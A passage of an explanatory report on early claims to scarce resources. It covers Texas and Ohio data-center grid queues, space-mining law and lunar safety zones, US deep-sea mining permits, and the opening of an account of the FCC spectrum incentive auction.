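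On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect and stopped new approvals until it was complete. According to his office, data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the 474 GW. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that developers must disclose their owners, tax breaks, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic. ERCOT must also verify that the Batch Zero projects are ready to build, for example by checking leases and permits.

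The pause delayed advanced projects along with speculative ones. In August, 17 large users had passed every check except final approval to connect, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). ERCOT also said it would miss the April 2027 date for finishing the Batch Zero study.

KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the projects in the audit had responded by December 3. But only six of more than 400 had said they would let ERCOT publish their individual answers. ERCOT suspected that many didn't want to reveal their exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county. It planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present the results a week later. The delays may continue after that, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium of her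 own.

### How a tariff shrank Ohio's queue

Ohio offers the clearest case of a queue shrinking after claimants had to commit money. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had stopped accepting new data centers because 50 customers had requested a total of 30 GW. In July 2025 the state regulator approved a tariff, or set of prices and contract terms, for data centers.

According to the law firm Vorys, customers already in the queue had 45 days to request a formal study and pay for it, at an estimated $10,000 to $100,000. Anyone who missed a deadline went to the back of the line. The contract is a larger commitment. For up to 12 years, a data center has to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, according to Energy Central's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*.

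New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* reports that by February 2026 the 30 GW of requests had fallen 81 percent, to 5.642 GW of signed contracts. The utility's director of economic development told E&E News that the rules were meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers" (*Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*).

Some of the projects that left may have been real. A company that expects to need 500 MW, but isn't sure, has good reason to avoid a 12-year commitment. It may build in another state or generate its own power. The fall therefore shows how few customers would accept these terms, but not how many were speculating.

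The president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association makes a different objection in Evans's *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). He says AEP never used the 30 GW figure for planning and hasn't lowered the forecast it gives PJM. A planning document from AEP, the utility's parent company, partly supports him. It starts with about 35 GW of requests in Ohio, keeps only customers who control their land and are ready to sign, and then counts 60 percent of the capacity they want, which was the minimum they had to pay for at the time. This method had already excluded many of the weak requests, so the forecast wouldn't necessarily fall when they left the queue.

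The tariff also favors customers who signed early. AEP Ohio has nearly 18 GW of data center contracts, about 12 GW of which it signed before the new terms applied. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* exempts these earlier customers for now, along with future data centers under 25 MW.

### Who pays if the demand never appears

Suppose a utility builds a $400 million line for a data center that reserves 1,000 MW but ends up using 300. If the data center pays only for its share of use, it covers $120 million, and the utility has to recover the other $280 million from its other customers. If it has to pay for 85 percent of what it reserved, it covers $340 million and leaves $60 million for them. Even then, those customers are protected only if the company stays solvent or has posted enough security.

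*Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), published by the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, supports the tariff on these grounds. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed it and proposed an alternative that the office says would have moved more of the cost onto household bills. The dispute is partly about who should bear the risk that a data center project does not go ahead. The company knows more than a household does about whether that will happen, which is a good reason to make the company carry most of the risk.

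The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff may hurt the customers it is supposed to protect, because strict terms could push data centers to generate their own power and contribute nothing to the cost of the shared grid. This objection is strongest where the grid has spare capacity, because a new customer there would help pay for lines that already exist.

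In Texas, the power company NRG (2025) suggested refundable security of, for example, $10,000 per MW, a fifth of what ERCOT later required for Batch Zero. Some in the industry want higher barriers. A consulting firm whose clients planned more than nine GW of projects proposed study fees of $150,000 to $300,000, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. Established developers can afford such fees and benefit if the fees shorten the queue.

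### Sites, turbines and ways around the queue

A developer can avoid the wait by generating power on site. The Buckeye Institute estimates that a gas turbine can start running in 12 to 18 months, compared with four to five years for a connection to AEP's grid. That assumes the developer can get a turbine, but manufacturers can build only a limited number each year and take reservations for future production, so there is a queue for turbines too.

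The Texas pause made it more attractive for data centers to supply all their own power, because those that do may not need ERCOT's approval. ERCOT also offers two intermediate options. A customer with its own generators can ask for a smaller connection. Customers can also connect before the utility finishes new lines if they let ERCOT reduce their supply when the existing local lines are full.

Kern (2026) observes in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the Texas projects getting built have both their own power and a customer. One example is a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection. According to Politico, the first data center permit after a separate freeze on environmental permits seems to have gone to SpaceX, which also plans data centers in orbit.

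Readiness rules also move part of the race to land, because a developer that has to prove it controls a site has a reason to tie up suitable sites before rivals do. The consulting firm in Texas wanted an exclusive option to buy or lease to count as proof. An option may cost far less than the land, so a developer could hold several and buy only one site. The National Law Review advises landowners to watch how long they give a developer exclusive rights, because a place in the queue doesn't guarantee that anyone will build.

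### Better measures than the queue

The officials responsible for the Texas queue don't believe its total. *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (Cobler, 2026) reports that forecasts based on the queue implied the state would have to more than quadruple its electricity production within six years. ERCOT itself called those forecasts wrong. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

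Duplicate and speculative requests are the main problem, but a queue would exaggerate demand without them. It counts each project's maximum power as though every project would use it at once, while a real data center adds equipment over several years. ERCOT's other counts are much smaller, though none of them is a forecast either:

| ERCOT's count in 2026 | Power requested | Problem as a forecast |
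|---|---|---|
| All large-user requests, August | 474 GW | Includes duplicates and projects that may lack land or money |
| Provisionally in Batch Zero, September | 191.8 GW | Comes before the readiness checks |
| Past every check but the last, August | 6.6 GW | Covers only projects due to start connecting in 2026 |

Signed contracts with minimum payments are better evidence of future demand than connection requests because breaking them is expensive. But they leave out projects still under negotiation and those that generate their own power. Forecasters could improve on both measures by tracking how much of the power contracted each year is eventually used, then discounting new contracts by the share that usually goes unused.

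They would also have to match requests by owner and intended tenant to remove duplicates. The Texas audit collects ownership information, but Senate Bill 6 requires developers to disclose similar requests only within Texas, so a company choosing between Texas and Ohio can still appear in both states' totals.

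## Space-mining laws: what the legal texts permit

A Texas utility can promise a developer a grid connection because it controls the wires, but no government controls the Moon, and the Outer Space Treaty forbids any government to claim it. Several countries have passed laws that let companies own what they mine in space, and lawyers disagree about whether the treaty allows this.

### The Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement

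The *Outer Space Treaty* took effect in October 1967 and has 118 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. It doesn't mention mining. Four of its articles, in the text that the United Nations (2002) printed with the other space treaties, bear on the question:

- Article I makes outer space, including the Moon, free for all countries to explore and use, and gives them free access to every area of celestial bodies.
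- Article II contains the non-appropriation rule. It bars national appropriation by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".
- Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize and supervise them.
- Article IX requires countries to act with due regard for one another's interests, and to consult before an activity that might cause harmful interference.

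Under the Outer Space Treaty, a company may land in a lunar crater with its government's approval, but the government can't give it ownership of the crater. A second company may land there too, as long as it shows due regard for the first. The treaty doesn't specify how far apart they must stay.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 is stricter. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, meaning they belong to everyone. No government, company or person can own the surface or the resources "in place". When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international system to manage it and share the benefits fairly, with special attention to developing countries. The words "in place" seem to allow ownership of material once it is removed, so even this agreement doesn't clearly ban mining.

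Fewer than 20 countries are parties to the Moon Agreement, and none of them has sent people into space on its own rocket. Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. Because a treaty binds only the countries that join it, the agreement's common-heritage rule doesn't apply to the governments most likely to authorize a lunar mine.

### What national laws let a company own

The United States passed the first law on owning space resources in 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed.

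| Law | Who can use it | What they can own | Permission required |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | US citizens and companies | Space resources they have "obtained" | The act creates no mining licence |
| Luxembourg, 2017 | Companies with their registered office and central administration there | Space resources, which the law declares capable of being owned | Written government authorization for the mission |
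| United Arab Emirates, 2019 | UAE nationals and companies, and others operating from the country | The act left the terms to later cabinet rules | A permit |
| Japan, 2021 | Operators with a Japanese spacecraft licence | Resources they extract under an approved plan and take into their possession | The spacecraft licence and approval of the plan |

The American act did not set up the supervision that Article VI requires. Congress asked only for a report on which powers the government would need and which agencies should have them, according to the text on Justia, a legal website. The laws of Luxembourg and Japan, by contrast, require missions to be approved. The UAE issued its regulation on space resources in 2023. Italy's 2025 space act requires state authorization for resource extraction, among other activities.

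Luxembourg's law doesn't require a company's owners to come from Luxembourg, so a foreign investor can set up a company there. Mining companies may therefore be able to choose the most convenient government, much as satellite companies do when they file for orbits.

None of the four laws gives a company title to the ground. An article in The Space Review finds the American act unclear on this point, because the act defines a space resource as any non-living resource in its natural place in outer space, and land fits that definition. But the act grants rights only over what someone obtains through "commercial recovery", and a company doesn't recover land by occupying it. The act also makes ownership subject to the international obligations of the United States, which rules out owning the ground. For the same reason, the act can't settle the dispute over extraction, since if the treaty forbids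 a company to own extracted ice, the act does too.

In Lueck's terms, these laws grant rights to a flow, not a stock. Suppose a company finds 10,000 tonnes of ice and can extract 500 tonnes a year. A rival with the same equipment arrives two years later. By then the first company has extracted 1,000 tonnes, and the two split the remaining 9,000 evenly, so the first company ends up with 5,500. To take everything before the rival arrived, it would have needed ten times as much equipment. The laws therefore encourage companies to extract quickly but don't directly reward them for finding the ice.

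### Is extraction a form of appropriation?

Supporters of these laws often compare space mining to fishing on the high seas. No country can own the middle of the Atlantic, yet a fishing crew owns its catch. Their argument has three premises:

- Every country is free to use outer space.
- Removing material is a form of use.
- The ban on appropriation covers places, not the material that someone removes from them.

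Few people dispute the general freedom to use outer space, but Article II forbids appropriation "by means of use". Mining may still be permitted, but its supporters have to show more than that it is a use.

The best evidence that countries may remove material from space comes from the early Moon missions. American astronauts and Soviet probes brought back rock and soil, and both governments treated the samples as their own without serious objection from other countries. This is good evidence that some removal is lawful, but weaker evidence for commercial mining, because Article I of the Outer Space Treaty separately protects scientific investigation and the missions took too little to make any site less useful to later visitors.

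The main disagreement is over whether the ban covers only places or also the resources in them. UNOOSA, the United Nations' space office, has published draft wording that describes space resources as "an integral part of outer space", in brackets to show that countries have not agreed on it. If that description is right, taking ownership of lunar ice means taking ownership of part of the Moon. Supporters of space mining can reply that fish are also part of the ocean until someone catches them.

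But ore, unlike fish, stays in one place and doesn't grow back. Once a company has removed all the ice from a crater, other countries still have free access to the crater but no ice to collect. A company could remove the whole of an asteroid ten metres across, and it would be odd if it could own all the pieces when nobody could own the asteroid. The objection is much weaker for ordinary lunar soil, because one company's digging leaves plenty for everyone else. The treaty's wording fits both readings, and the answer may reasonably depend on how much of a deposit one operator takes and how long it keeps others away.

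Some defenders also argue that Article II bans only *national* appropriation, which would leave companies free to claim what governments can't. Another article in The Space Review argues that the ban covers companies too, because Article VI makes countries responsible for them. This is convincing, since otherwise any government could get around the ban by having a company make the claim. But it doesn't settle whether extraction is appropriation. If a government may extract and own ice, Article VI gives no reason to bar a company it supervises from doing the same.

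### The Artemis Accords and the UN draft

The United States has sought support for its reading through the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space that it and seven other countries launched in 2020. Section 10 affirms that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. The word "inherently" means that some extraction could still count as appropriation. The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas where an operator asks others to coordinate with it.

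The Accords had 76 signatories on September 28, 2026, according to NASA (2026). Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026) listed 65 in May, and neither Russia nor China was among them. The Accords are a political commitment and don't change the treaty, but lawyers can use how countries apply a treaty as evidence of what it means. If most spacefaring countries treat extraction as lawful, the opposing view will become harder to defend.

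However, the number of signatures probably overstates support for the resource clause. NASA's announcement that Côte d'Ivoire had signed lists five commitments, including rendering aid and sharing scientific data, but none concerns who owns resources. It also presents signing as a way to take part in lunar exploration with NASA, and a country with no interest in mining could sign for that reason alone. Several parties to the Moon Agreement, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, have also signed the Accords. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session* records that Mexico still stressed "shared benefit, and non-appropriation" at a meeting in 2025.

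The meeting was discussing draft principles from a UN working group on space resources. Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) says the group began in 2022 with a five-year mandate. The group's October 2025 draft included a clause similar to the one in the Accords, but only as a possible addition. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists the clause among the proposals on which members had not reached a common understanding.

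In April 2026 the group's chair reported more discussion but no agreement. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, he and the vice-chair were to send governments a consolidated draft by early September. The group planned up to six more meetings from September 24 and aimed for consensus by 2027. Even consensus may change little, because the text may have to stay vague about extraction to win everyone's acceptance, and under another bracketed passage in the draft preamble, the principles would create no binding rights or obligations.

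### Deep-sea mining as a test of the fishing argument

Miners also want the nodules on the floor of the Pacific. These are potato-sized lumps containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. The richest known area, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, is between Hawaii and Mexico, beyond any country's waters. Nodules are more like lunar ore than fish, because they stay in place and take millions of years to form.

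For minerals like these, most countries gave up the fishing rule. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the international seabed a common heritage and created the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to manage it. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the convention has 172 parties. The ISA has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, and 17 of them cover 1.23 million square kilometres of the zone. It also holds areas in reserve to benefit developing countries, so the first companies aren't entitled to everything. The ISA has not finished its rules for commercial mining, and no company has yet applied to it for permission to mine.

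Critics of space-mining laws can cite this history to show that most countries rejected first possession when they had to choose a rule for minerals that don't move or grow back. Supporters can answer that changing the rule took a new treaty, and that few countries joined the equivalent treaty for the Moon.

The United States never joined the sea convention. Groves (2012), in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, argues that it doesn't need to, and that membership would make American companies pay excessive fees and royalties to the ISA. The country has had its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, since 1980. Under the Act (text on govinfo), seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, and the United States claims no ownership of the seabed or its resources.

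The seabed act rests on much the same reasoning as the space act of 2015, but it goes further toward a system of claims. It gives priority to the earliest application that meets its requirements. A licence keeps other American companies out of the area while its holder explores, and requires the holder to work diligently. A company can therefore secure a site before it extracts anything, and has a reason to file first. But the act gives no right to exclude a company that holds an ISA contract through another country.

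On April 24, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining. Since then, at least seven companies have filed about a dozen applications with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. Alberts and Alegría count nine that still seem to be active. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas that companies hold or seek under US law total about half the area that the International Seabed Authority (ISA) has already designated for mining. Some of these areas overlap with ISA contract areas or reserved areas, and some overlap with one another.

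### How far the applications have got

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has gone furthest, through its American subsidiary. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together, and the subsidiary applied the next day. The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA’s Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) describes a site of about 65,000 square kilometres with an estimated 619 million tonnes of nodules. The company had originally asked to mine about 25,000 square kilometres.

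NOAA found the application complete in April and took public comments until October 19. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that a decision was due by mid-December. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that this decision concerns certification, a finding that the company has the money, equipment and expertise to proceed. An environmental review and another round of comments would follow before NOAA could issue a permit.

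Predictions of when that will happen differ. The company expects to finish the process by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Van Dyke reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that a senior NOAA official promised the first recovery permit within 12 months. The later date is more plausible, because the company's schedule would leave only about three months after a December certification.

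A court could also slow the process. In May NOAA certified the company's separate application to explore another area of about 122,000 square kilometres. Two conservation groups sued on September 30, accusing NOAA of withholding studies and other material that the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). If they win on this ground, NOAA might have to repeat a step, but the ruling wouldn't decide whether the United States may authorize mining at all.

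### Whose permission will others accept?

The ISA and the European Commission dispute the legal basis for American permits. A treaty doesn't normally bind a country that hasn't joined it, so critics rely on customary international law, the rules that countries follow in practice because they regard them as binding. With 172 parties, the convention is strong evidence of such a rule for the seabed. A country that objects to a customary rule from the start may be exempt from it, which supports the American position because Congress passed its law two years before the convention. But Congress meant that law to apply only until the negotiations ended, which makes it weaker evidence of a lasting objection.

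The same argument would be harder to make against American mining on the Moon, because few countries accept the common-heritage rule there. If the United States is willing to issue seabed mining permits despite an opposing treaty with 172 parties, the Moon Agreement is unlikely to restrain it in space.

The area The Metals Company wants under US law partly overlaps areas where its subsidiaries in Tonga and Naoero (long known in English as Nauru) hold ISA exploration contracts. Those contracts may protect the company if the American permit proves to be worth little abroad, although the ISA could object to the company using both.

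Legal title to mined material is useful only if other people accept it. The company is considering existing overseas plants to process its nodules, as well as new ones in the United States. A country that belongs to the convention could refuse to let in nodules mined without the ISA's approval, or its courts could hear a rival's claim to them. Lunar ice sold to NASA for use on the Moon would avoid this problem, because buyer and seller would both accept American law. Platinum from an asteroid would have to reach buyers on Earth, some of whom might be in countries that reject the seller's title.

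Permissive laws also do not guarantee that anyone will mine. NOAA issued four exploration licences four years after Congress passed the seabed act, and Lockheed Martin still holds two of them. But in July 2026 NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed no commercial recovery permits, and nobody has yet mined the deep seabed on a commercial scale.

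## Scarce lunar sites and safety zones: surveys and practice

None of the four space-mining laws lets anyone own lunar ground. But a country or company may be able to keep others off a small, valuable spot by putting equipment there. How much that matters depends on how many such spots the Moon has.

### Light, ice and radio quiet

Most of the Moon has about two weeks of sunlight followed by two weeks of darkness. Suppose a base needs 100 kilowatts at all times and its batteries store 200 watt-hours per kilogram. It would need about 168 tonnes of batteries to get through each night. If the longest dark period were three days, 36 tonnes would be enough.

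Some high ground near the poles has much shorter nights. The Moon's axis tilts only 1.54 degrees, compared with 23.5 for the Earth's, so the Sun at the poles stays close to the horizon all year. It lights ridges and crater rims from the side but never reaches the floors of some deep craters. The science writer Camille Flammarion called the lit places "peaks of eternal light" in the nineteenth century, before anyone knew whether they existed.

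Water ice may have survived in the dark craters. A base could turn it into drinking water, breathable air or rocket fuel, as KRDO explains, and so bring less from Earth. In *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016) put the permanently dark area at about 0.1 percent of the lunar surface, or some 38,000 square kilometres. Well-lit ground is far scarcer. They expect it to be most valuable beside a dark crater, because anyone extracting ice needs power.

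The far side of the Moon attracts astronomers because the Moon blocks radio noise from Earth. The far side covers half the Moon, so land there is plentiful, but radio quiet is easily lost. Scientific American notes that anyone working there needs a relay satellite to communicate with Earth, and the satellite's signals can disturb a telescope that observes at the same frequencies. As with broadcasting in the 1920s, a site is worth little if other people's transmissions interfere with its use.

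### How much ground stays lit

Several spacecraft have mapped the poles from orbit. A 2005 survey that Elvis and colleagues cite found narrow strips near the north pole that seemed to be always in sunlight. It found none at the south pole, at least at the 500-metre scale it could measure. A 2010 survey identified four southern peaks that are lit more than 80 percent of the time. Astronomy's *How NASA plans to build a moon base* therefore overstates the sunlight when it says polar ridges catch it "perpetually".

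At ground level, each southern area that is lit more than 70 percent of the time covers only a few hundred square metres. But according to a 2014 study, solar panels raised 10 metres above the ground would be in sunlight more than 90 percent of the time across a region of 200 by 500 metres.

Towers can also shade one another because the Sun is so low. When it is 1.5 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre tower on level ground casts a shadow about 380 metres long. The shadow sweeps all the way round each month as the Sun circles the horizon, so a newcomer who built on the same ridge could cut off the first user's power for part of the month.

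The total area of the peaks is uncertain. Elvis and colleagues give it as about one square kilometre in their summary, but elsewhere as a hundredth of a billionth of the Moon's surface, which would be 380 square metres. The larger figure fits their other numbers better, since the region in the 2014 study alone covers a tenth of a square kilometre. The total depends on how much darkness a user can tolerate and how high the panels stand.

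Map detail also limits these estimates. *Geologic History of the Shackleton Crater Region Near the Lunar South Pole* (Wueller, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a height map with one point every 20 metres, and some of the lit strips are narrower than that. A lander would have to examine the ground at close range before anyone could plan where to put each panel.

### A telescope that nobody may approach

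Elvis and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how one user could take a whole ridge. Earth's atmosphere blocks radio waves longer than about 10 metres, so astronomers can't study the Sun at those wavelengths from the ground. A telescope on a well-lit lunar ridge could observe the Sun almost without interruption. It could be as simple as a bare wire on posts, but the wire would need to be at least 100 metres long for astronomers to tell roughly where the waves came from. A small rover could unroll it along the ridge.

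Any electrical equipment nearby would interfere with the signal, and a visitor might knock over the posts. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens every installation on the Moon to representatives of other countries on a reciprocal basis, but visitors have to give notice so that both sides can take precautions against disrupting normal operations. Since every visit would disrupt the telescope's operations, its owner could turn everyone away by asking them to respect the treaty, without claiming any territory.

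A country that wanted the same ridge for solar panels could ask for consultations, but the treaty provides no way to settle the dispute if those fail. The owner could then demand something in return for leaving. This would be a de facto claim, meaning control that others respect in practice although no law grants ownership.

A power line along the ridge would exclude other users less, because they could drive beside it or cross it on a ramp without interrupting the current. Solar panels fall between the two cases, since visitors could come close as long as they built nothing that blocked the light.

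The telescope's owner would also have to convince others that the research was genuine and needed that ridge. Elvis and colleagues concede that the north pole seems to offer better light for the telescope. They propose judging such projects by whether their effect on a site is proportionate to their scientific aim and whether the operator has taken reasonable steps to leave room for others. To show that outsiders can recognize a pretext, they cite the International Court of Justice's 2014 ruling that Japan's whaling program was not for scientific purposes. But Japan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and a country occupying a lunar ridge might not.

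They also suggest licences that expire or need renewal, possibly with compensation for countries that lose access. A time limit would reduce the reward for being first, as it does for patents. But some authority would have to issue the licences, and they doubt governments could agree on a new treaty to create one.

### What a safety zone asks of others

The Artemis Accords offer a more modest way to manage neighbouring operations. Section 11 describes a safety zone as the area where an operation, or an accident during it, could reasonably cause harmful interference. The zone's size should reflect the type of operation and rest on accepted science and engineering. The operator announces the zone to the other signatories and the UN, changes it as the work changes, and ends it when the work stops. Other signatories agree to give notice and coordinate before they operate inside it.

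Landers must keep some distance from other equipment because their exhaust throws up lunar soil at high speed. SpaceQ reports that NASA will keep its new rovers about two kilometres from landings for this reason. A circle with that radius covers 12.6 square kilometres, more than twelve times the larger estimate of the total area of the peaks of eternal light. If nobody may land within two kilometres of a base, one well-placed base could keep rival landers away from all the valuable sites on a ridge.

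Supporters can reply that a safety zone doesn't ban anyone. The Accords ask visitors to coordinate, not to get permission, and commit signatories to free access to all areas. The treaty already forbids harmful interference, so countries would have to keep their distance even without safety zones. An operator that publishes a zone at least has to give a reason for its size. In the base example, a second country could land two kilometres away and drive to the ridge.

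This reply works for most operations, because they end, allow visitors or have alternatives nearby. It fails for the wire telescope, which allows no visitors and could stay for decades on a ridge with no good substitute. The zone would be temporary only in that it would end if the owner chose to leave. The other signatories could ask for an explanation, but the Accords give nobody the power to rule that a zone is too large.

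The rules may also create bad incentives. A safety zone's size depends on the operation, so a country that wants more room has a reason to choose delicate equipment. And since a zone lasts only as long as the work, a country may keep a cheap instrument running to hold its place. Miners on American public land did much the same when they carried out assessment work only to keep a claim.

China and Russia, the countries most likely to dispute an American zone, haven't signed the Accords and so haven't promised to respect one. The Belfer Center's *The New Space Race* predicts that the American and Chinese bases will test safety zones in practice, and says that countries haven't yet developed routines for giving notice and coordinating.

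### The reactor and the keep-out zone

American officials already treat exclusion as a real possibility. On July 31, 2025, Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, signed a directive to speed up work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon. According to its text in NASA Watch's *Lets do nukes on the moon*, China and Russia had announced at least three times since March 2024 that they would put a reactor there by the mid-2030s, and the first country to do so "could potentially declare a keep-out zone" that would hamper an American base.

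The directive doesn't explain what would make such a zone lawful. Scientific American suggests that a country could rely on the treaty's duty of due regard, since others shouldn't interfere with sensitive equipment. That duty would justify a zone large enough to protect the reactor and keep people away from its radiation, but it wouldn't obviously justify closing a whole ridge, particularly if the operator could shrink the danger area by burying the reactor.

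Duffy was less careful in public. The American Nuclear Society's *NASA, DOE solidify collaboration on a lunar surface reactor* quotes him as saying that the best part of the Moon has both ice and sunlight, and that the United States wanted to "get there first and claim that for America". If he meant a claim of sovereignty, Article II of the treaty forbids it. But his remark and the directive are good evidence that fear of being shut out can start a race even when the winner gets no legal title.

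The directive set demanding targets. SpacePolicyOnline's *In Moon Race with China, Duffy Wants Fission Surface Power* reports that it called for a 100-kilowatt reactor, while earlier projects had aimed for 10 and 40 kilowatts. The reactor was to be ready for launch in late 2029, according to The Nightly's *NASA fast-tracks putting nuclear reactor on Moon*. SpaceDaily reports that NASA had spent $200 million on small reactors since 2000 without getting one ready to fly.

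A working reactor would also make the lit ridges less important. A base with 100 kilowatts of nuclear power could keep running through a two-week night, so its builders could choose a site for its ice or safer ground. Countries might then compete less for the ridges, though they could still want the same craters.

### American and Chinese plans

Elvis and colleagues think a race for lunar sites would resemble the European scramble for Africa more than the American frontier, because governments with large resources would lead it. Current plans fit that comparison, although NASA relies heavily on private companies for landers.

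In 2022 NASA named 13 possible regions for its first crewed landing, each about 15 kilometres on a side. SpaceNews reported that some overlapped with Chinese candidates. Two of NASA's regions were next to Shackleton, a crater whose rim includes the south pole. NASA later cut the list to nine and dropped both Shackleton regions, which seemed to reduce the conflict. It has since chosen one of them, the Shackleton Connecting Ridge, as the primary site for its base.

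China's preferred site for its Chang'e-7 robotic mission is on Shackleton's rim, according to The Planetary Society's *Chang’e-7*. SpaceNews thinks this may be the other region that NASA dropped. Both countries want good light close to a dark crater, which leaves few choices within each 225-square-kilometre region, though two landers with overlapping regions won't necessarily compete for the same spot. China designed Chang'e-7 to land within 100 metres of its target, so it can aim for a particular stretch of the rim.

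Both countries have had delays. China postponed Chang'e-7's launch in August 2026, and CBS News' *China postpones Chang'e-7 moon launch as mission fails to meet launch conditions* says the space agency gave no specific reason. Clubic's *La Chine annonce un atterrissage habité sur la Lune avant 2030* attributes the delay to a tropical storm and gives 2027 as the new date. It also reported in November that Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket was still grounded and that SpaceX's Starship was not yet operational. NASA is relying on those two companies to develop its crewed landers.

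| Mission | Latest planned date | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Griffin, US robotic lander | End of 2026 | South polar region |
| Endurance, US robotic lander | No earlier than autumn 2026 | Shackleton Connecting Ridge |
| Chang'e-7, Chinese robotic mission | 2027 | Shackleton's rim preferred |
| Artemis IV, US crewed landing | 2028 | Near the south pole |
| First Chinese crewed landing | By 2030 | Probably away from the pole |
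| US base for long stays | 2030s | Shackleton Connecting Ridge |
| Chinese base, with Russia | Mid-2030s | South polar region |

According to Scientific American, China's plan for its first crew prioritizes safety, as Apollo's did, while the United States is aiming for the more dangerous polar terrain. Robotic missions and bases may do more than these better-publicized crewed landings to decide who holds the best sites, because they leave equipment behind. NASA announced Endurance as the first of its Moon Base missions, so American hardware could reach the Connecting Ridge before any astronaut does.

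### How much ice can anyone recover?

The value of these sites depends heavily on ice that nobody has measured well. Chang'e-7 is meant to make the first direct search inside the permanently dark craters, using a small spacecraft that can hop into one. The Planetary Society says NASA's VIPER rover, which will also look for ice near the south pole, could launch in 2027.

Finding ice doesn't guarantee that a base can use it. If ice makes up 5 percent of the soil by weight, a base that recovers all of it has to process 20 tonnes of soil for each tonne of water. At half a percent, it has to process 200 tonnes. The ice may also lie too deep to reach cheaply or be mixed with other frozen substances that have to be removed. Mining would take place in extreme cold and darkness, with power from a reactor or from solar panels on the crater rim above.

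Both governments are therefore committing to sites before they know what those sites contain. As in the earlier land example, the most optimistic claimant will tend to move first and may spend more than the resource is worth. Early results from Chang'e-7 or VIPER could prevent some of that waste, but they would cover only a few places, and rich ice in one crater wouldn't establish how much there is in the next.

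## Undoing early claims: spectrum buybacks, land reform and restitution

The first holders of a resource may be the wrong ones, because others could use it better or because the holders took it from someone else. A government can then reallocate it to new holders by purchase, law or force. Restitution is narrower and means returning the resource to those who lost it, or paying them for it. Nobody has counted how many claims from past rushes governments later reversed. In the best-recorded cases, reversal took from about five years to more than a century.

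### The last seller's advantage

By 2010 only about 10 percent of American households with a television still received programmes over the air, but each station held a licence for 6 megahertz. Mobile phone companies wanted those frequencies. Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017) explain in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* that the two sides were unlikely to trade on their own, because a phone company needs a large unbroken block of frequencies and would have to buy out every station in it.

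Suppose a block of spectrum is worth $300 million to a company, and the ten stations in it are worth $10 million each to their owners. Once the company has bought nine, the tenth owner can demand nearly $300 million, because the other nine are useless to the company without his. This hold-out problem makes every owner want to sell last, and a company that foresees it may never start buying.

In 2012, Congress guaranteed each station coverage of its area but not the use of its existing channel. If an owner refused to sell, the FCC could move that station to another channel and make room by buying a different station nearby. One owner's refusal no longer blocked the whole deal, and stations in the same area had to compete to be bought.

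### How the incentive auction worked

The FCC opened the auction on March 29, 2016, aiming to clear 126 megahertz. It began with a reverse auction, in which the price falls until only enough sellers are left. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the FCC calculated its offers. It scored each station by how many people the station reached and how many other stations it could interfere with, then multiplied the score by a base price that started at $900. The maximum score was one million, so the highest possible opening offer was $900 million.

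An owner could accept the offer or leave the auction and stay on the air without payment. Before lowering a station's price, the FCC's software checked whether that station would still fit into the remaining channels alongside every station that had left the auction. If it fitted, the owner got a lower offer and had to choose again. If it didn't, the FCC could no longer promise the station a channel, so the agency froze the price and would pay that amount if the auction succeeded.

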